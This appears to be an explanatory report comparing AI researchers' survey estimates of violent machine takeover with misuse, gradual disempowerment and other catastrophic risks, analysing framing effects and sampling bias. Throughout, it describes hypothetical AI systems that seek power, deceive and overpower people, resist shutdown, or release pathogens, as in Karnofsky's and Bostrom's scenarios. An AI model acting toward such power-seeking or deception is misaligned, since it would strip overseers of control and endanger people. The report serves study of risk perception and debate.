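# How seriously AI researchers take the risk of violent machine takeover, compared with other catastrophic risks

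## What violent machine takeover means and what it is compared with

A violent machine takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems deliberately take control of humanity by killing, injuring or threatening people on a large scale. Some AI researchers rank it among the gravest dangers of the century. Others think it is far less likely or pressing than people using AI to harm each other, or than older dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

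Hardly anyone asks AI researchers about violent takeover itself, which makes it hard to count who holds which view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), then the largest survey of the field, asked 1,321 researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or strip it of power in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. A respondent who wrote 10% may have been thinking of an armed machine revolt, a virus that terrorists built with a chatbot's help, or a slow, nonviolent slide into irrelevance, and the answer does not show which. Researchers' views on violent takeover therefore have to be inferred from their answers about wider outcomes, which requires knowing exactly what each question covered.

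### Deliberate, violent, takeover

"Deliberate" means that the system pursues control, whether or not it hates anyone. *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in Claims Journal, describes the worry that people might be in the way of a model's goal. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper clip maximiser, a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable system the same reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. A machine told to make paper clips and a machine told to cure cancer would both get further with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch them off. Researchers dispute whether real systems would act on such reasons.

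A machine takeover is deliberate, so a catastrophe that no machine aimed to cause counts as an accident. For example, two armies might hand their defences to automated weapons, and one system might misread the other and start an exchange that escalates faster than any officer can stop it, killing millions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats it as conceivable that AI could even lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, is more doubtful. Vermeer's team examined whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases, but not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer wrote that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, and that one requirement was for the AI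 to set extinction as its objective. If that is right, accidents with AI can still be catastrophic, but they are unlikely to cause human extinction.

Gradual disempowerment is the nonviolent catastrophe, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over work and decisions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account, the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Older accounts of AI catastrophe, such as those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, mostly describe systems that seize control rapidly, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts them with a newer group of gradual scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)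 traces one route in which capable systems spread because they are useful, displace human labour, and leave people unable to afford what they need to survive. Many people could die this way without being attacked.

A quick and fully deliberate takeover can also happen without force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagined AIs that would "deceive, manipulate, and overpower humans as needed". Such AIs would use force only if they needed to, so a system that could get its way by persuasion would have no reason to hurt anybody. The wider term, misaligned AI takeover, means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity, by force or otherwise.

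"Takeover" means lasting control, which even a lethal attack may not achieve. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could be capable of "taking over" the internet and doing billions of dollars of damage. Suppose such a swarm also deliberately cut the power to hospitals, and patients died. If engineers cleared the infected machines within a month and governments kept governing, this would be a violent attack but not a takeover, because humans would still be in control.

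Loss of control is a broader and looser term than any of these. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a weaker definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A footnote in that paper defines "unintentional" loss of control as loss that no human intended, whatever the system was aiming at, so a takeover can count as unintentional even if the machine carried it out deliberately. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people have long been able to lose some control to systems far short of superintelligence.

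In this report, "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone is harmed by force. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it. Violent takeover is by definition a form of active loss of control.

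### The rival dangers

Misuse means people using AI to do deliberate harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Claims Journal, many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries, not in AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity. A related risk is AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting control of a state or the world. This could be as bloody and as permanent as a machine takeover, but humans would be in charge afterward instead of AI.

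Violent takeover competes for attention with gradual disempowerment and with existing harms such as disinformation, deepfake fraud and discrimination by automated systems. It also competes with dangers that can arise without AI. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction.

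These classes overlap, which makes them hard to count separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the others' anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covered harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon. Another, dangerous capabilities, covered harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

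A rogue AI system that released an engineered pathogen to break human resistance would be a very clear case of violent takeover. Under the definitions, this scenario belongs in the dangerous capabilities category, where a single score also covers terrorists and laboratory accidents. A panellist reading quickly may well see the word "pathogen" and classify it under weapons instead.

Asking for a single cause of extinction does not separate the risks cleanly, because the categories can overlap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the extinction question and had each choose a primary cause from four set out by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside in 2023: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Malicious use includes the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents. The AI race includes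 people ceding control to AI under competitive pressure, which is roughly the same as gradual disempowerment. If someone deliberately released an agent that then seized power for its own ends, the case would fit both malicious use and rogue AI.

### What the numbers measure

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail. Vermeer calculates in *Scientific American* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A takeover requires only that the survivors submit, and nearly everyone could survive.

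People disagree about whether disempowerment without extinction is as bad as extinction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but grants that someone optimistic about the future such AI systems would build could consider it much less bad. People also mean different things by p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. "Catastrophic" can refer to much smaller harms. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial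 losses alone.

Probability, concern and priority are also different things. Probability is how likely an event is, while concern also reflects how bad it would be. When Grace and colleagues had researchers rate eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but their ratings don't show whether they thought it especially likely or especially disastrous. Priority also depends on where effort does the most good now. In the same survey, 54% called the alignment problem (roughly, that an advanced AI may deliver what people asked for and not what they wanted) very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Similarly, a researcher can consistently give takeover a 10% probability and want the next grant to go to pandemic surveillance.

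The choice of average also affects the result. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. The 1,321 answers to the extinction question showed a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. "One in twenty" and "about one in six" are both fair summaries, but neither shows how much the respondents disagreed. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

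The wording of a question also affects the answers, which researchers call a framing effect. Grace and colleagues asked a different random group a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment that results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Respondents may have given higher answers because a named mechanism is easier to picture. Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a related 2023 study of college graduates. Estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they asked the question. The low answers came from people who had seen example odds of other rare events.

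### Whose views

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction. Similar but milder self-selection affects all four groups whose views people usually cite. These groups overlap, since many company staff publish papers.

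Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the broadest group. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues. They offered $50 and described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried. Only 15% replied, and researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were markedly less likely to respond. The team found no sign of strong bias, and only about a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Both findings count against the suspicion that enthusiasts filled the sample, but the second also means that most respondents, though experts on AI, are not experts on this question.

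Specialists in AI risk have thought about the subject at length, but people who already find the danger credible are the most likely to become specialists. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and asked them to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers were a small group, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field also found that 63% of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, and that the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. The specialists may know an argument that the others have missed, or it may be that only people inclined to believe the argument bother to learn it. A survey taken at one moment cannot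 show which explanation is correct.

The third group is forecasters, above all superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, compared them with specialists in a tournament on long-run threats to humanity. Their record is a qualification, but it comes from questions with short time horizons, as the organisers' own post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, acknowledges. Recruitment was partly voluntary. *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. The effective altruism movement has long treated such risks as a leading cause, so its forum is not a neutral place to recruit volunteers.

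Company staff work closest to the most capable systems and have the most at stake in what the public believes about them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the leading laboratories find doomsday arguments tempting because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks". Worried staff may also leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. If laboratories attract worried people and then lose some of the most worried, the opinions of those who stay are a poor guide to what an average researcher would think after working closely with the systems.

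## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction

Most of the numbers quoted about AI researchers and human extinction come from a single series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Grace and colleagues published the last two rounds together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, but the newest answers date from October 2023. Respondents had seen GPT-4 and Claude 2 but none of the systems released since, so their answers show what the field thought three years ago.

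### Who answered, and what each person saw

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the team contacted only authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, because it had to share the email addresses with another survey, and 738 people (17%) replied. For 2023 the team added four more venues. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 authors, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the added venues, so the rounds are roughly comparable.

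In a small experiment, the team offered $50 to one-twentieth of its list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money replied far more often, so the team then offered payment to everyone. The survey took a typical respondent 16 minutes, and 95% of those who started it finished.

The survey software assigned most questions at random, so each person answered only some of them. This kept the survey short and let the team test wording. If two large, randomly chosen groups answer two versions of a question differently, the wording is the likely reason. About half of the respondents saw the broadest of the extinction questions, and a quarter saw each of the other two versions. One version has only 655 answers from 2,778 respondents because the rest never saw it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions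 they were shown.

### Four questions about the worst outcome

In all three extinction questions, respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the stated cause and in whether there was a deadline.

A fourth question went to everyone. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

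| Question | What it covers | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "Future AI advances" cause the outcome, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "Future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
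| Long-run impact | High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Respondents disagreed widely. On the broad question, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points, more than the mean itself. On the long-run question, one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance, while 42% gave them less than 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

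The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad long-run results was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. It is a little surprising that worry did not rise on this measure, because researchers came to expect the technology much sooner over the same period. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority did grow, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

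### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

The broad question covers everything the control question does, plus terrorists with AI-designed viruses, wars between AI-equipped armies and every other route to the same outcome, so its answers should have been at least as high. They were lower in both years. In 2022 the medians were the same as in 2023, and the means were 20.5% for the control question and 15.7% for the broad one.

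Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Someone who wrote 10% for the control question might well have written 15% for the broad one. The inconsistency is between two groups that should have held about the same opinions, because the team formed them at random. In 2023 the mean for the control question was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the broad one, even though the broad question includes every outcome the control question covers. Chance is a poor explanation, because given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups, it would produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points only one time in twenty.

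The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it was. Most people seem to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. On the broad question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51% on the control question. That difference of about four percentage points moved the median from 5% to 10% because it pushed the share past one half.

Naming a mechanism may have raised the answers, but some respondents may also have misread the control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans turn out to be unable to control advanced AI. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of such a failure, and a 50% chance that extinction or something similar would follow, should answer 10% to the question as written but would answer 50% after misreading it. If one in twelve such researchers made this mistake, the group's mean would rise by about three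 points, which is the whole gap. The published figures cannot show which explanation is correct.

The long-run question produced an even larger discrepancy, this time between answers from the same people. The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, well below the mean for any of the extinction questions. It ought to have been higher, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and presumably some other horrors, and because respondents had to assume that the technology would arrive. The format may be responsible. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to take every point for "extremely bad" from another outcome, whereas someone filling in a single blank can write 15% without lowering any other number.

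Researchers were at least as inconsistent about dates. One random group forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. Another group forecast the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answer gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and they accept that large framing effects are a reason not to treat any one of the averages as an accurate guide.

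This makes it hard to tell how much of the 5% is fear of machine takeover. Subtracting the figure for loss of control from the figure for all AI-caused extinction does not give the risk from misuse and accidents, because with the 2023 means the result is minus 3.2%. The control question is still the closest of the four to misaligned AI takeover, because it excludes catastrophes in which people remain in command of the AI. But it covers people who carelessly stop supervising their systems as well as systems that fight their supervisors, and it does not mention force.

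### Whether AI systems will seek power

Another part of the 2023 survey relates more closely to the risk of deliberate takeover. Between 649 and 667 people estimated the chance that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. These included traits related to how capable, predictable, trustworthy and self-directed the systems would be. Respondents chose from bands running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "even chance" meaning 40% to 60%.

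Grace and colleagues found that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. 81% thought the same about talking like a human expert on most topics, and 69% expected systems that often surprise people. Respondents judged "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits. It was the only one with a median below even chance, although respondents were far from unanimous about it.

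The survey's power question comes closest to the word "deliberate" in the definition of violent takeover, because it is about what the machine does, while the extinction questions are about what happens to people. A machine that takes actions to attain power is pursuing control, whatever its reasons. Grace and colleagues call this trait "arguably the most sinister" of the eleven, since Carlsmith's prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on it.

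Respondents who gave power-seeking in 2043 a low rating could still expect a takeover later. The survey's forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, so they might expect dangerous power-seeking only from systems more capable than those of 2043. The phrase "takes actions to attain power" is also vague. It covers a trading program that follows its owner's instruction to gain influence over a company as well as a program that secretly copies itself onto government servers, but only the copying looks like the start of a takeover. A machine could also seek power without hurting anyone or without succeeding.

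On the other hand, the typical respondent thought it less likely than not that even a few of the world's most advanced systems would be power-seeking. Anyone who cites the 5% median as proof that AI researchers fear a machine revolt should also cite this answer.

### Thomas Dietterich's refusal and the reply

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions, as in previous years, came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

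Such a critic might point to the long-run question. To answer it, researchers had to assume for the sake of argument that machines will one day outdo people at everything. The question gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad result, though it also gave rapid growth in human flourishing as its example of an extremely good one.

Katja Grace, who has led every round, replied to this and similar criticisms in the FAQ she published in October 2025. On framing, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The team had also tested its questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered, to check that people understood them as intended. All four wordings gave a median of 5% or 10%, so Grace concludes that the finding is robust.

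The researchers' 5% estimate is robust to those four wordings, but none of them gave respondents the odds of other rare events for comparison. Providing those odds drastically lowered college graduates' estimates in the study by Karger and colleagues. Grace and colleagues concede that something similar might happen with AI researchers, though expertise and mathematical training may make them less susceptible. Nobody has tested this on researchers, so we don't know whether their estimate would stay near 5% or fall to a small fraction of a percent.

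Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics tend to decline and worried people tend to accept, which would make the median too high. Grace offers evidence against this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering, but they could see no more than three pages of questions, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Even if the 5% who quit early, and another 5% who skipped an extinction question, had all been the least worried people in the sample, the medians would still have been 5%.

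Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey just to raise an alarm.

Refusals like Dietterich's could make the survey's median too high. On the long-run question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. Suppose that everyone who stayed away because of their opinions would also have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered. The median would then fall below 5% only if such refusals made up about one in six non-respondents or more. A tiny informal poll that Grace mentions put the share at something like one in ten, and Grace doubts that it was even that high. So the median would probably still be at least 5%, but the margin is not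 huge. Some of the known gaps in the sample would instead make the figure too low, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

The survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, and this is another possible source of bias. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias.

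None of this answers Dietterich's complaint that asking the question spreads the idea. Grace's reply to critics who call the estimates guesswork addresses it more directly. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. That finding holds even if the numbers are poor forecasts, and Grace sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. The survey is strong evidence that many AI researchers did not dismiss the danger in 2023, but weak evidence about how large the danger is.

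### Other surveys, and newer ones

A different team got a lower number from nearly the same population. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of them (about 20%) took part. The survey asked about the long-run results of high-level machine intelligence, with the same five categories. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. The gap is small in absolute terms, but 2% is less than half the figure that people often repeat as if it were the profession's settled view.

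In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who publish on computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of a target population of 6,323 researchers, 327 took part. Among those respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

In one respect, this question is closer to machine takeover than the AI Impacts extinction questions are, because it is about harm caused by decisions that machines make. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus would not obviously count. But an automated weapon that misreads a radar signal and starts a war would count, even though that is an accident rather than a takeover. The word "plausible" is a bigger problem. One researcher might call a 2% risk plausible and another might not, so the 36% cannot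 be turned into a probability or used to tell whether these researchers were more or less worried than the ones who gave AI Impacts a median of 5%.

General optimism about AI is hard to convert into a probability of extinction, because someone who thinks things will probably turn out well can still give extinction a 5% chance. When the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic.

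AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace said the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since.

More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in a November Digital Journal article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable ("frontier") systems. The weight this result deserves depends on which researchers the survey reached and how many replied.

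In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, the current speed by 27% and a faster rate by 38%. It is hard to compare that 35% with the majority for slowing down three years later, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress worldwide, not just the frontier, and did not offer stopping as an answer. Researchers can also want to slow down because they fear mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks or systems that improve themselves beyond anyone's control, so we cannot tell from this majority how many of them expect machines to seize power.

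## Surveys that rank takeover against other dangers from AI

Some surveys ask researchers to compare the dangers of AI instead of putting a probability on one of them. This avoids part of the trouble with extinction estimates, because someone who can't choose between 2% and 10% may still be sure that terrorists using chatbots are more worrying than rogue machines. In three such surveys, with very different designs, respondents ranked AI systems with the wrong goals below the harm that people do with AI. The size of the gap depends on how each survey divided up the dangers and whether it asked about worry or likelihood. Specialists in AI safety are more pessimistic, but a recent survey of them found more support for extra work on human power grabs than on rogue machines.

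### Eleven scenarios

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed with 79%. Two scenarios each had 73%: AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Worsening economic inequality came fifth with 71%.

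Two of the eleven scenarios are about AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, someone fails to set a powerful system's goals correctly and it causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. In the other, systems pursuing the wrong goals gain great power and leave people with less say in decisions. Grace and colleagues rank the scenarios by how much extreme concern they drew, with the catastrophe seventh and the reduced role for humans tenth. A scenario in which automation leaves people struggling to find meaning in their lives ranks last.

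The paper's text gives exact percentages only for the top five scenarios, but we can estimate a range for the two wrong-goals scenarios. AI Impacts reports that at least a third of respondents rated each of the eleven scenarios a substantial or extreme concern, so both wrong-goals scenarios fall between a third and the 71% for inequality. The original summary of the results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, also says that six scenarios worried more than half of respondents. The top five are among these six, so at most one of the wrong-goals scenarios passed 50%.

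The catastrophe scenario comes closer to violent takeover than any of the survey's extinction questions, because it describes a machine with the wrong goals using weapons. The scenario about dangerous groups also describes AI putting terrible weapons to use, but there people choose to do the harm. Researchers were more concerned about the dangerous groups scenario.

The thirty-year window may explain some of this. It ends in 2053, and the respondents' combined forecast gave only a 50% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would be feasible by 2047. A researcher who fears such machines but expects them around 2060 could honestly say that they deserve only a little concern before 2053, but would have no such reason to discount deepfakes, which already existed.

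Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised speculation about human extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. This is a fair description of the extinction questions, but the ranking partly answers his complaint. The eleven scenarios do name mechanisms, and most researchers who considered them put the urgent problems first, as van Erven does.

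### A blank box

Any list of scenarios steers people towards what is on it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this by asking researchers to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, criticises the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers for the probability of human extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as able to predict the future and leaves no room for those who would describe the risks differently.

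The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between 2020 and early 2024. In June 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey. The final dataset had 4,260 responses, roughly 4% of those invited, and 3,718 respondents wrote something in the box. The researchers sorted these answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing each answer in up to three.

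Researchers most often named malicious use as their greatest worry about AI (10.6% of answers), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). More named hype (5.1%) than alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%, about 126 people).

The 3.4% understates worry about takeover, because answers expressing that worry were split across several categories. The answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" was counted under existential risk, while one about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share human interests was counted under alignment and control. Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories total 12%, but the true share must be lower, because some answers probably fell into more than one category and many worries about alignment have nothing to do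 with takeover.

The categories also split up worry about what people do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So even on the most generous count for takeover, about twice as many researchers worried mainly about how people use AI as about what AI might do by itself.

Some respondents had evidently considered machine takeover and dismissed it. One was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but feared that armies, criminals and greedy companies would use much stupider AI for their own ends. The team uses this answer as its example of malicious use.

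The response rate was so low that the opinions may well be unrepresentative, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are weaker evidence of views at the companies that build the most capable systems. The answers are also more than two years old. However, nobody prompted these researchers to say that they cared more about criminals than about rogue AI, which makes it harder to blame the result on the wording.

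### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

Only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, while the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave advanced AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. These results are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with fake videos. If the videos worry all of them more, nobody will name extinction as their main worry, but the median probability of extinction will still be 5%. The same could happen with a median of 20%.

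The question format also affects the results. AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the chance of extinction. O'Donovan's team asked for their single greatest worry, so extinction counted only if respondents thought of it themselves and put it first. If takeover were every researcher's second-greatest worry, this survey would not have shown it.

The two results are consistent, but together they make it unclear how seriously researchers take their own estimates. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and it is hard to see how deepfakes could do comparable harm. Mowshowitz similarly argues, about the eleven scenarios in *AI Impacts Survey*, that anyone who really saw a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should be extremely concerned about it, but that many respondents who gave such numbers do not seem to have been.

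There are several possible explanations for this. The extinction questions included permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anybody. Most of them also had no deadline, and people tend to worry less about what may happen after they are dead. Some researchers may think nothing useful can be done about takeover yet. Many people may also write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If that is the main reason, the worry rankings are a better guide to what researchers believe than the probabilities are.

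### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

When people can name three worries instead of one, a survey also records some of the risks they would rank second. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and the University of Queensland, experts chose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth place at 21.6%. AI pursuing its own goals did not make the top five.

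The study also asked for probabilities. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice. They first assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe for the most relevant risks were:

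| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

The figure of about 17% is the sum of the 9% that remained and the reported fall of eight percentage points. At about 17%, AI pursuing its own goals is roughly level with power centralisation and competition. The gaps between these risks are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities alone runs from 16.9% to 26.4%.

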